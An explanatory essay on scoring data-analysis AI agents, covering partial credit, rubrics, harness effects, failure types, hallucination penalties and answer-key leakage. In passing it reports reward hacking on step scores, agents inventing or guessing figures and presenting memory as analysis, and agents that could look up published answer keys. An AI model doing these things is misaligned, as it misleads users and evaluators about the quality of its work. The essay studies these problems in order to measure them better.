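If an expert will review the work, the average share of criteria met is more informative than an all-or-nothing score, especially alongside the number and seriousness of the misses. Artificial Analysis also publishes the share of tasks on which an agent misses no more than one or two criteria, which roughly indicates how many documents need only small corrections. The best evidence would be a trial comparing how long experts take to correct the agent's work with how long they take to do the work themselves.

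Someone choosing between two agents should look at both scores. When the scores rank the agents differently, as they do for Muse Spark and Astra for Law, reading some of the failed work can help explain why. A buyer who can check every statement against its source might reasonably prefer the agent that meets more criteria, but one who can't should probably avoid an agent that averages more than one misleading statement per document.

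Developers need a measure that shows progress before an agent can complete whole tasks. On questions with ten steps, raising *p* from 50% to 70% increases the strict score only from 0.1% to 2.8%. On 133 questions, 2.8% is about four correct answers, which is easy to mistake for noise. An average over steps would rise by 20 points. But to decide what to fix, developers need the results for each step. For the fee agent, the most useful finding is that its code checked five conditions and skipped four.

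## Ways to measure partial progress

To score an agent step by step, someone has to decide what counts as a step and how to check it. The methods that take the least work reuse a benchmark's existing answer key, while those that take the most need experts to write a full analysis or a list of criteria for every task.

### Overlap and closeness

If the answer is a list, a grader can count the items the agent got right without any new annotation. *Precision* is the share of the agent's items that belong in the key, and *recall* is the share of the key's items that the agent found. The usual way to combine them is the F1 score:

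F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This works out as twice the number of correct items, divided by the combined length of the two lists. Suppose five fee rules apply to a payment:

| Agent's answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five rules | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Four of the five | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0 |
| The five rules and three wrong ones | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0 |
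| Three of the five and two wrong ones | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

In the DABstep run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned 32 rule numbers, including all the correct ones. Its answer would get an F1 score of 0.97 if 30 of those rules applied, but 0.40 if only eight did.

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, even when one matters more to the user. An investigator looking for fraud may prefer a list with a few extra names to one with a name missing, but a list of rules for a billing system that applies all of them must contain no extras. An agent can also get a high F1 score without doing any analysis when most of the possible items belong in the key. If six of ten shops meet a condition, an agent that lists all ten scores 0.75.

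Some graders check only recall. In the Data Agent Benchmark, Ma and colleagues pass a list if every correct item appears in the response, whatever else it contains, so an answer like the 32 fee rules would get full marks. They accept this because catching false additions would take human reviewers or an LLM judge. *DSABench* (2026), which tests whether agents choose the right databases for a question, counts choosing an unnecessary database as a type of failure, even when recall is high.

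The equivalent for numbers is a score for closeness. Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues (2025), in *KramaBench*, set 104 analysis tasks over about 1,700 files. They use F1 for lists and the following formula for estimates, where *x* is the answer and *k* the key:

score = 1 / (1 + |*x* − *k*| / |*k*|)

LAMBDA's p-value of 0.006, against a key of 0.012, would score 0.67 under the formula. That seems reasonable for an analysis that differed from the key's only in the number of tails. But any answer between zero and twice the key scores at least 0.5, so an agent that answered "0" to every such question would get half marks. Lai and colleagues limit this problem by using the formula only for answers such as predictions. They mark counts either right or wrong.

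Giving credit for close answers can also reward a rough memory of the data. In *OfficeQA Pro*, models given no documents got under 3% of the answers exactly right, but 17% to 24% of their answers were within 5% of the answer key.

### Sub-questions

A question that asks for several values can earn credit for each. In InfiAgent-DABench, which requires a named field for every quantity, Hu and colleagues calculate two averages alongside the all-or-nothing score. For *N* questions, with *m* fields in a question and *c* of them correct:

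average by question = (1/*N*) × Σ (*c* / *m*)

average by field = Σ *c* / Σ *m*

Suppose three questions have one, two and seven fields, and an agent gets one, one and three of those fields right, respectively. The agent scores 33% if a question counts only when every field is right. Averaging the fraction of correct fields in each question gives 64%, and dividing all correct fields by the total number of fields gives 50%. The last method gives the seven-field question 70% of the weight.

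Both averages can be computed from the existing answer key alone, but they measure how far an error spreads through the outputs, not how much of the work was right. In the income-tax regression, a single mistake can lose half the marks or all of them. An agent that rounds the slope too early still reports the right slope and gets half marks, while an agent that misreads one of the fourteen receipts gets both fields wrong and scores zero.

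### Key steps of a reference solution

Lai and colleagues also scored the steps before the answer. For each KramaBench task, one contributor wrote a solution in code, another tried to solve the task independently, and someone else compared the two. The team then used OpenAI's o3 to draft lists of the steps that any correct solution must contain, such as identifying which column holds the temperature, and people edited the lists. The benchmark has 633 of these sub-tasks, about six per task.

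The lists of key steps support two scores. The design score is the share of those steps that an LLM judge finds in the agent's solution. For the sub-task score, the agent answers a separate question for each step, such as which column contains the temperature.

The team tested both on DS-Guru, a simple framework that asks a model to plan and code a solution. In one version, the model saw only the task and the names of the files. In another, it also saw samples of the data and could revise its code after reading the error messages. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the levels are out of date, but the contrast between the scores is still informative:

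| Model | Final answers, file names only | Final answers, data and errors | Design, file names only | Design, data and errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 9.6% | 22.1% | 40.6% | 41.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.5% | 14.4% | 31.1% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3.7% | 10.0% | 27.4% | 14.7% |
| GPT-4o | 1.6% | 8.3% | 30.8% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 6.4% | 18.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.2% | 4.5% | 26.7% | 16.8% |

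Seeing the data improved all six models' final answers but lowered five of the six design scores. A model that hasn't opened a file may write a longer, more generic plan that happens to mention more of the key steps. Whatever the cause, o3 scored about 41% on design without seeing any data, so a similar score from another agent is weak evidence that it understood the files.

The sub-task score has a different problem. With data and error messages, o3 scored lower on the sub-tasks (19.8%) than on final answers (22.1%). If every task requires all its steps, the steps should be easier than the whole. Asking about a step in isolation probably removes context that the agent would have had while working on the full task. The agent may also reach the final answer by another route, and partial credit raises the final-answer scores.

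Partial credit can make even final-answer scores hard to compare. Lai and colleagues report 50% for smolagents, an agent that explores the files over many steps, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compare this with 22.1% for DS-Guru. DS-Guru must have earned partial credit for near misses, because it scored 3.5% on the 12 astronomy tasks, where one correct answer alone would give 8.3%. But the smolagents scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks in every subject area (for example, 4 of 12 in archaeology, 2 of 12 in astronomy and 4 of 9 in biomedicine), for a total of 52 out of 104. The same is true of smolagents with three other models, which would be a strange coincidence if its near misses had also earned partial credit. Smolagents is almost certainly the better agent, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

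Judging designs also takes a lot of computation. For one run with o3, it used 116,805 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), compared with 4,501 for grading the final answers.

### Comparing the analysis itself

A grader can compare the structure of the agent's analysis with that of a reference analysis, instead of checking a list of steps. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos, 2026), a survey of systems that answer questions from tables, describes an analysis as a graph. Each operation is a point, arrows show which results each operation uses, and other links connect operations to tables. A structural score measures how much of the agent's graph matches the reference graph.

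The arrows matter because the right operations in the wrong order can give a wrong answer. Ma and colleagues describe an agent that had to find the average rating of books by decade. It averaged the reviews of each book and then averaged the books, which gives a book with one review as much weight as a book with a thousand. Written out as operations, the two analyses look like this:

- **Reference:** join reviews to books → group by decade → average
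- **Agent:** join reviews to books → group by book → average → group by decade → average

The agent's five operations include all three of the reference's, so comparing operations alone gives an F1 of 0.75. The agent's four arrows include only one of the reference's two, which gives an F1 of 0.33. The lower score better reflects that the agent's analysis computes a different quantity.

Partial progress is hard to measure mainly because two good analysts often make different choices. BLADE, a 2024 benchmark by Ken Gu and colleagues, therefore uses independent expert analyses of 12 research questions. It matches the agent's variables, transformations and statistical models against the experts' choices. Language models mostly produced basic analyses. Agents that could work with the data made more varied choices, but the range was still limited.

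Few benchmarks use that much expert work. Gomm and colleagues found that benchmarks largely check an answer or analysis against a single reference, and that in all but two of the benchmarks they examined, most questions have more than one possible interpretation. An analysis that differs from the reference may therefore be a good answer to another reading of the question. Even identical methods can look different as graphs. For example, one programmer might sort a table and take the first row, while another computes the maximum.

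### Annotated reasoning chains

MoNaCo, a benchmark published by Tomer Wolfson and colleagues in 2025, has 1,315 questions that each take dozens and sometimes hundreds of steps. Annotators broke each question into smaller ones and answered those by hand, so a grader can use these intermediate answers to look for the first point where a model went wrong. The best model reached an F1 of 61.2% on the final answers.

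Scoring a chain by its share of correct intermediate answers can count one early mistake many times, as grading every turn does. School examiners avoid this with follow-through marks. If a pupil makes a mistake in part (a) but uses the wrong value correctly in part (b), part (b) still earns full marks.

A program can do the same if the reference solution is runnable code. In the income-tax example, the grader would run the reference regression on the fourteen receipts the agent copied, including the misread one. The result is [0.103, -198.023], exactly what the agent returned. The agent therefore copied thirteen of the fourteen figures correctly and made no mistake in the regression. A grader could not learn this from exact match or the field scores. The method needs a record of the agent's intermediate values, and it works only if the agent's steps correspond to the reference's.

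### Rubrics

For work without a reference solution, experts can write a *rubric*, a list of criteria with a weight for each. An LLM judge decides how far the work meets them:

score = Σ (weight × credit) / Σ weight

DSAEval, a 2026 benchmark of data-science problems, has a judge assess an agent's reasoning, code and results separately. This can give credit for a sound analysis with a wrong final number, but the reliability of the assessments depends on the judge.

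An overall score also doesn't show what an agent is good at. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, consists of long business projects with thousands of input files. A panel of models grades the finished work against rubrics and compares it in pairs. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 were practically tied overall, with ratings of 1694 and 1685. But Fable 5.1 met more of the rubric criteria (61.5% against 57.2%), and its rating was 45 points higher for analysis and 77 points lower for presentation. On the usual scale for such ratings, a judge would prefer Fable 5.1's analysis in about 56% of comparisons and Opus 5's presentation in about 61%, so which model is better depends on whether other people will see the document.

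### Changing one condition at a time

Researchers can also learn where agents fail without giving any partial credit. They keep exact match, make one part of the task easier and see how many more answers are right. The Databricks researchers did this for OfficeQA Pro by changing two conditions. The agent either had to search the whole archive or received the right pages, and the documents were either PDFs or text that Databricks' software had already *parsed*, or converted into readable text and tables. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 133:

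| Agent's model | All PDFs | All parsed text | Right PDF pages | Right pages, parsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 (48.1%) | 72 (54.1%) | 81 (60.9%) | 89 (66.9%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 48 (36.1%) | 75 (56.4%) | 73 (54.9%) | 87 (65.4%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 24 (18.0%) | 39 (29.3%) | 52 (39.1%) | 62 (46.6%) |

The effects of parsing and retrieval are unusually easy to separate for Opus 4.6. Giving it parsed text adds 8 correct answers whether or not it has to search, and giving it the right pages adds 17 whether or not they are parsed. It therefore missed about twice as many questions because of retrieval as because of parsing.

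The effects of parsing and retrieval are harder to separate in GPT-5.4's results. Parsing adds 27 correct answers when the agent searches the whole archive but only 14 when it has the right pages. Providing the right pages adds 25 correct answers if the documents are PDFs and 12 if they are parsed. An agent can't easily search a scan for a phrase, so bad parsing causes failed searches, and no single number measures how many answers are lost to retrieval alone.

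Giving the agent the right pages spares it the search and also shows it which issue has the figure it needs, so it no longer has to choose between a first estimate and a later revision. It also shortens the run, and in long runs agents lost track of results they had already checked. Parsing can also make some questions harder, because the parsed text leaves out charts, which about 3% of the questions require.

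Opus 4.6 still failed 44 questions when given the right pages as parsed text. Most of the remaining errors across the agents were errors of analysis, either rounding or wrong formulas, but some came from using the wrong row or column of a table, and others from a wrong figure on the web. A few of the failures may be correct answers marked wrong because of a faulty answer key, since Parsewise disputes 15 of the keys.

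The differences are also net figures. If parsing fixed 14 of Opus 4.6's answers and spoiled 6, the gain of 8 would have a standard error of about √(14 + 6), or 4.5 questions, and could easily be due to chance. If parsing fixed 8 and spoiled none, the same gain would be unlikely to be due to chance. Distinguishing these cases requires results for each question or repeated runs.

Based on a reading of the failures, *OfficeQA Pro* attributes a failure rate of 40% to 50% on the original PDFs to parsing errors, such as misread numbers and misaligned tables. Yet with text from Databricks' parser, failures on the whole archive fell only from 69 to 61 for Opus 4.6, from 85 to 58 for GPT-5.4 and from 109 to 94 for Gemini. The two findings can both be right, because cleaner text corrects an answer only if nothing else was wrong with it, and the parser makes mistakes of its own.

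In a similar test in KramaBench, giving smolagents only the files it needed raised its score with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 50% to 59%, so most of its failures weren't caused by missing the right file. On the wildfire tasks, however, DS-Guru with o3 fell from 50.7% to 32.5% when it received only the right files. There are only 21 wildfire tasks, so some of the drop may be noise.

Ma and colleagues scrambled the data and normally gave agents hints about how they had done it. Removing the hints changed the average scores by no more than four percentage points, but on one question a hint misled an agent. The agent had the right answer, read a hint about mismatched identifiers that applied only to other questions, and replaced its answer with a wrong one. Without the hint, it answered correctly in two of five attempts.

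### Harness effects

The four conditions in *OfficeQA Pro* show how much a score can change while the model and questions stay the same. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also share an underlying model, but Fable 5 scored 57.9% in Databricks' run on page images, while Mythos 5 scored 67.1% in Anthropic's run on extracted text.

Parsing may not explain the whole nine-point gap. According to the original system card for the two models, Anthropic selected the relevant documents in advance, which would have made the search easier. The later system card for Fable 5.1 repeats the 67.1% without mentioning the selection.

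The gap between models also differs between the same two harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 66.2% in Anthropic's harness, less than a point behind Mythos 5, and 48.1% in Databricks', almost ten points behind Fable 5. Anthropic's harness supplied selected documents in clean text, which apparently removed most of the difficulties that separated the models. Its comparison would be more useful to a buyer with a well-organised archive, and Databricks' to one with boxes of scans.

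A model's score depends on the agent software it runs in. On the same parsed archive, switching from the developer's own agent to one built by Databricks raised Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score from 29.3% to 42.9% and Opus 4.6's from 54.1% to 57.1%. The same switch lowered GPT-5.4's score from 56.4% to 51.1%, which put it behind Opus 4.6. Tools also have a large effect. Given the right PDF pages, Opus 4.6 scored 36.1% when it had to answer in a single call and 60.9% as an agent.

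Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* reports another comparison, on the newer benchmark's 90 questions, with the same exact-match rule and no tolerance. Moving Fable 5 from Anthropic's coding agent to Genie, Databricks' commercial agent, raised its score by 14.4 percentage points, or 13 questions. The move also cut the cost per question from $37.36 to about a ninth of that, because Fable 5 had kept looping through attempts to parse documents. Databricks reports an average gain of 15.3 points in a comparison of four models and 24.0 points in one of five, so the benefit depends heavily on the choice of models. Genie came with its own parser, search and tools, but the comparison doesn't show which of them helped, and Databricks has a commercial interest in the result.

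Crashes can affect a ranking. On Toolathlon, the office-work benchmark, Anthropic's scores for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were about three points higher than those on the public leaderboard. Anthropic attributes the difference to runs in which the leaderboard's software produced no output, which the leaderboard counts as failures by the model. This happened in 8 of 324 runs for Sonnet 5 and 11 of 324 for Opus 4.8.

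### Sorting failures by stage

The remaining approach is to read failed runs and classify the mistakes. Two of the people behind the Data Agent Benchmark examined 30 failures and defined five types, one of which covers crashes and timeouts. GPT-5 then applied the definitions to a larger sample, with one failed run for each combination of agent and question. To check the results, the team had GPT-5.4 repeat the classification. These are the shares among runs that finished with a wrong answer:

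| Type of failure | Example | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan | Averaging the books' averages | 31% | 42% |
| Wrong data | Looking for a book's language in the wrong column | 11% | 13% |
| Wrong implementation | A search for "MALE" that also matches "FEMALE" | 57% | 44% |
| No real attempt | Refusing without using any tool | 1% | 1% |

Both models classified far fewer failures as wrong data than as planning or implementation, so that finding is fairly solid. The split between planning and implementation is much less certain, because GPT-5 counted almost twice as many implementation failures as planning failures, while GPT-5.4 counted nearly equal numbers.

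Planning failures and implementation failures overlap. On the patent questions, which no agent answered correctly, dates appear in forms such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019". The agents wrote fixed search patterns that missed some of these forms. That is an implementation failure if a better pattern would have worked, and a planning failure if the agent should have used a different tool.

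The shares also depend on the benchmark. Ma and colleagues gave their agents a description of every database and its columns, which made choosing the right data comparatively easy. Agents on OfficeQA Pro had to search 89,000 pages, and giving them the right pages raised the number of correct answers by 12 to 28.

Finer error categories can make it easier to see what to fix. *DSABench* separates cases in which the search system never returned a necessary database from those in which the agent saw the database and left it out. A better search system would help only in the first case. *DSABench* also has a category for agents that ask the user for clarification and then ignore the reply.

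### Objections to scoring steps

An agent scored on its steps can lose marks for using a valid alternative method. Suppose a question asks for a year's spending and the reference solution adds up twelve monthly figures. An agent that finds the annual total in another table skips all twelve steps. The simplest remedy is to give full marks for a correct final answer and use step scores only for wrong ones. But an agent that uses the alternative method and makes a mistake at the end still gets too little credit. Lai and colleagues tried to include only steps that every solution needs, but they drew up each list from a single reference solution, which makes it easy to overlook other methods.

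Easy steps can also inflate the score. One correction is to measure how much an agent earns without doing the work, and to count only what it earns beyond that:

adjusted score = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The natural baseline for o3's design score on KramaBench is the 40.6% it got from file names alone. With that baseline, its 41.6% with data becomes an adjusted score of less than 2%. In the ten-shop example, where listing every shop gets an F1 of 0.75, an F1 of 0.80 becomes 0.20. The correction requires only one extra run per benchmark, but a single baseline won't be right for every task.

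Another risk is that a model trained on step scores may learn to earn credit without solving the task. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a simulated cyclist rewarded for moving towards a goal but not penalised for moving away. It learned to ride in circles near the start. Rewarding the net change in distance to the goal would have removed this incentive, because a full circle would have earned nothing.

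This remedy doesn't help if the measure of progress is easy to satisfy. KramaBench's design score counts how many key steps a solution covers and doesn't penalise unnecessary ones, so a model trained on it could learn to include every operation that might be relevant. Deducting points for extra steps would discourage this, but it would also penalise an agent for checking its work. Training on the final answer and using step scores only for diagnosis is safer, although it gives a weak model very little to learn from. Developers who train on step scores should track exact match on separate questions, and stop if the step scores keep rising while exact match doesn't.

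## Guesses, invented figures and refusals

An agent that fails a question can leave its user with a nearly right figure, a made-up one, an error message or an honest admission that it doesn't know. Exact match gives all of these zero. Suppose the key to a question about a shop's fraud rate is 0.0812, and the grader allows only for rounding in the fourth decimal:

| Agent's output | What happened | Score | What the user has |
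|---|---|---|---|
| 0.081 | The agent rounded to three decimals | 0 | A usable figure |
| 0.0760 | The agent couldn't open the payments file and gave a rate it considered typical | 0 | A false figure that looks real |
| Nothing | The code crashed | 0 | No answer, and a reason to rerun the task |
| "Cannot tell" | The agent couldn't work out which payments were fraudulent | 0 | No answer, and a hint about what is missing |

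Published scores can hide the same differences. In one test, *OfficeQA Pro* gave models web search but no documents and required them to answer in a single call. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 3.01%, or four questions out of 133. But Opus 4.6 ran out of tokens before giving a final answer about 80% of the time, and Gemini only 15% of the time. A user would therefore have received at most about 23 wrong answers from Opus 4.6 and about 109 from Gemini, although Opus 4.6 wasn't withholding answers out of caution.

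### What counts as a hallucination

In data analysis, a *hallucination* is a figure or method that has no support in the files or in any outside source the task allows. The 0.0760 in the table is an example. In a calculation error, the agent starts from real figures but computes the result incorrectly, for example by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*. Misreading "508" as "608" is also an ordinary error, because the agent read a real cell that a reviewer can find.

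An agent's method can also lack support. Egg and colleagues report that agents on DABstep sometimes "hallucinate incorrect analysis plans", and that the agents often started calculating before reading the part of the manual that defines the terms. If a manual defines the fraud rate by the value of payments and an agent assumes it is based on the number of payments, the agent's method is invented, even though every figure in the calculation may be real.

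Agents with access to the right files can still invent figures. On OfficeQA Pro, agents that lost track of earlier results during long searches gave approximations when they reached their step limit. An approximated answer would look the same as one from a completed search.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as any plausible falsehood, including a miscount of the letters in a word. The definition based on files doesn't cover every plausible falsehood, but it does cover a correct number that an agent recalled from training and presented as the result of an analysis.

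### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, compare language models to students taking an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average. *Abstention*, declining to answer or saying that the data don't settle the question, earns nothing. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. This is true of any model, including one that can search documents.

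"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular benchmarks, nine of which give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded rubric, but "I don't know" might still score lower than an answer containing a falsehood.

Data-analysis agents have little incentive to guess blindly, since a random number almost never matches a key with three decimals. They have more incentive to guess once they have narrowed the answer down. Suppose an agent finds two totals for the same year in different Bulletins and can't tell which one is the expected answer. Picking one earns half a point on average, while reporting both and explaining the problem may earn nothing. Under exact match, the agent scores best by picking one, and it gains nothing by mentioning the doubt.

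That follows from arithmetic, but Kalai and colleagues also claim that models keep hallucinating after training because developers optimise them for such scores. This is plausible, especially when developers train models on benchmark questions, as Databricks intended with OfficeQA. But it is harder to prove than the arithmetic, and models differ more than one would expect from this claim.

AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining:

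guessing rate = wrong / (wrong + abstained)

The same formula works for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The results in *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper, give a rate of 99% for o4-mini and 33% for GPT-5-mini. OpenAI made both models and faced much the same accuracy benchmarks with each, so scoring can't fully explain how much a model guesses.

Both tests measure recall of facts rather than data analysis, and a model that guesses a date it doesn't know may behave differently when it has a file to check. The rate is also a poor guide to the number of wrong answers. A model with 95 right answers, 5 wrong and no abstentions has a rate of 100%. One with 40 right, 12 wrong and 48 abstentions has a rate of only 20%, but makes more than twice as many errors.

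### Charging for wrong answers

The usual remedy is to take points off for errors. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −*L*. An agent with probability *p* of being right can expect:

*p* − *L* × (1 − *p*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, set that fraction equal to *t* and solve for the penalty:

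*L* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) An agent that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. At 75% it breaks even, and at 90% it can expect 0.6 points. Ordinary exact match is the case where *t* is zero.

A builder can create the same incentives without negative scores by giving 1 point for a correct answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for an error. With *t* = 0.75, an agent should answer only if it estimates that its chance of being correct is above 75%.

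Many exams have used such penalties. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) calls this an open rubric. An agent that knows the penalty can guess freely when it is low and answer more cautiously when it is high. If the penalty isn't stated, the developer has to choose one level of caution for every test, and an agent tuned for one penalty will do badly under another.

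The SimpleQA results from OpenAI show how much the penalty matters. The last three columns give points per 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point, GPT-5-mini scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 points (the two-percentage-point gap in accuracy divided by the 49-percentage-point gap in errors). GPT-5-mini is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a correct one does good.

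### Tests and objections

In the 2026 study, Kalai and colleagues tested whether penalties would change which methods look worthwhile. They had four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answer every SimpleQA question twice, compare the two answers, and abstain if they disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this check reduced the number of wrong answers but also lowered accuracy for all four models. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the check, but under open rubrics it was worth adopting.

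This is useful but not very surprising, because a rule that rewards abstaining tends to favour a method that abstains more. It doesn't test whether developers working under such a rule would build models that hallucinate less. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer by rewarding models for saying "I don't know" during training. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The experiments included maths problems but no long analyses of files.

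The check could also be used in data analysis, though the agent would have to run twice. Databricks researchers did something similar for OfficeQA Pro. They ran an agent up to four times per question and submitted the most common answer, or a random one if every run gave a different answer. Guessing at random makes sense under exact match, but with a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, the agent should abstain.

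Penalties work well only if agents can judge their own chances. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which restates the argument about guessing, describes models as systematically overestimating how likely they are to be right. An agent that is 80% sure but right only 65% of the time will answer at *t* = 0.75 and lose 0.4 points per question on average. The penalty is supposed to expose this overconfidence, but a low score could then come from either poor analysis or poor self-assessment.

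A more serious problem for data analysis is that the penalty is the same for every error. The federal debt total that was 0.01% off would lose 3 points, and so would an invented figure. Kalai and colleagues accept that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is too crude, but defend it as better than sorting them into only right and wrong.

Penalties also magnify the benchmark's mistakes. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a penalty of 3 lowers a perfect agent's score from 95% to 80%. False rejections by the grader have the same effect. If a grader wrongly fails one correct answer in ten, an agent with an 80% chance of being right has only a 72% chance of passing. At *t* = 0.75, it should then abstain from a question it can probably answer. Builders should therefore fix the answer keys and the comparison rule before introducing a large penalty.

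The choice of *t* is also somewhat arbitrary, because the harm from a wrong answer depends on who uses it. A benchmark can avoid choosing by publishing the numbers of correct, wrong and abstained answers, so that readers can calculate a score for any penalty. This also avoids ranking an agent that gets many questions right below one that declines them all. In March 2026, the best agent on the original OfficeQA Pro files answered 64 questions correctly. If its answers to the other 69 were all wrong, a penalty of 3 points for each would give it −143 points, while an agent that declined every question would get 0. The agent that declines everything is not the better analyst, even though a company that loses three times as much from an error as it gains from a correct answer would do better with no agent.

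### OfficeQA Pro without the documents

Databricks researchers also asked the OfficeQA Pro questions with no documents and no web access. GPT-5.4 got one of the 133 right, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got three each. The models declined to answer 10% to 15% of the questions, which *OfficeQA Pro* treats as a sign that they recognised the limits of their knowledge.

If so, the models recognised far too few of the questions they couldn't answer, because at least 97% of the questions were beyond them. By Artificial Analysis's formula, their guessing rate was roughly 85% to 90%. But the prompt encouraged guessing, because under its rules the models "must always provide an answer", could never ask follow-up questions, and would fail if they gave no final answer. Declining meant disobeying the prompt, so the remaining 10% to 15% is a poor measure of how often the models would decline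 if they were free to.

The agents that searched the full archive had almost the same instructions, so their scores can't show whether they would admit to an incomplete search. Other benchmarks suggest that refusals are rare when agents have files to work with. In the Data Agent Benchmark, only about 1% of the classified wrong answers came from agents that made no real attempt.

The near misses are harder to interpret. Counting them, 17% to 24% of answers were within 5% of the key, which is too many for pure chance. A model that knew only that an answer lay between 100 million and 1 billion dollars, and picked a figure at random on a logarithmic scale, would land within 5% about 4% of the time. But a model could get this many near misses without remembering the exact figures. If its estimates were spread evenly up to 25% on either side of the right answers, a fifth of them would be within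 5%.

The models' written reasoning suggests that at least some near misses came from real but misapplied knowledge. On a question about a federal debt ratio, models recalled figures from the Office of Management and Budget instead of the Treasury Bulletin and used the wrong definition of debt, and their answers were about 0.5% off. In other cases they used figures from the wrong context or misremembered the latest data.

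Asking each question several times would help distinguish remembered figures from guesses, since a model should repeat a figure it remembers but vary its guesses. In an example from the 2025 paper, the open model DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and gave three different wrong dates, although it was instructed to answer only if it knew. The test isn't conclusive, because a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

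The distinction matters less for grading than it seems. A close figure from memory may be a reasonable estimate if the agent labels it as one. If the agent presents it as coming from the Bulletins, it misleads the user about its source, even if the figure is right.

### "Not Applicable" in DABstep

In DABstep, the reply "Not Applicable" is a claim about the question, not an admission that the agent doesn't know the answer. For example, if the question is whether a shop risks a fine for its fraud rate, and neither the data nor the manual mentions fines, "Not Applicable" is correct, and an agent that says "yes" or "no" has made up an answer.

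An agent that can't work out the fee rules has no separate reply for saying so. If it answers "Not Applicable", it gets zero on most questions but full marks on any question where that is the key. If "Not Applicable" were the key for one question in twenty, an agent that gave this answer every time would score 5% without opening a file.

The empty string, DABstep's reply for an empty list, causes a similar problem. If a harness records a crashed run as an empty string, the grader could mark the crash as correct. A third reply, such as "Cannot determine", and a separate record of crashes would solve both problems. The builders would also need to include some questions that the files can't answer. If every question has an answer, as in OfficeQA Pro, abstaining is at best a way to avoid an error, and the benchmark can't test whether an agent notices that information is missing.

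### Right answers from unsound work

Exact match can also give full marks to an analysis that doesn't deserve them. A guess is most likely to be right when a question has few possible answers. One DABstep question asks which card scheme had the highest average fraud rate in 2023. Four schemes appear in the sample run that Egg and colleagues print, so a random choice among them would be right a quarter of the time.

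DABstep's variants don't lower the average score from guessing, since an agent that guesses on 16 variants of a four-way question still gets four right on average. But they make lucky guesses easier to detect, because the chance of guessing all 16 correctly is about one in 4 billion. To use this, the builders would have to report how many core questions an agent answers correctly in every variant. Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer would bring the average score from guessing among four options to zero (0.25 − 0.75 / 3 = 0).

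Guessing seems to add little to scores on DABstep. The weakest model in the original tests, Llama 3.2 1B, solved one of the 72 easy tasks and none of the 378 hard ones. A model that small may also have failed to use the required format, so a better test would be a program that returns a random valid option for each question.

Errors can also cancel out. If an agent loads the payments file twice, it doubles both the fraudulent payments and the total, so the fraud rate is still 0.0812. The same code would get the total fees wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code for the fee question skipped several conditions, but it would still return the correct list for any shop and date where those conditions don't exclude a rule. Variants do help here, because a flawed method is less likely to give the right answer for 16 different shops and months.

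### Answers found online

An agent can also find the answer key. The GitHub page that held the OfficeQA Pro keys until May 2026 also had the questions and links to the source documents. The agents had web access because some questions need outside figures. When Databricks tested human annotators, it withheld the benchmark's name so they couldn't look up the answers.

In the March 2026 tests of single calls with web search, none of the models referred to the GitHub page. *OfficeQA Pro* acknowledges the risk that models could find the page, and takes the result as a sign of their limited search abilities. The result is not very reassuring, because agents that search better are more likely to find the answer keys. Closing the page in May also didn't remove copies that other people had made.

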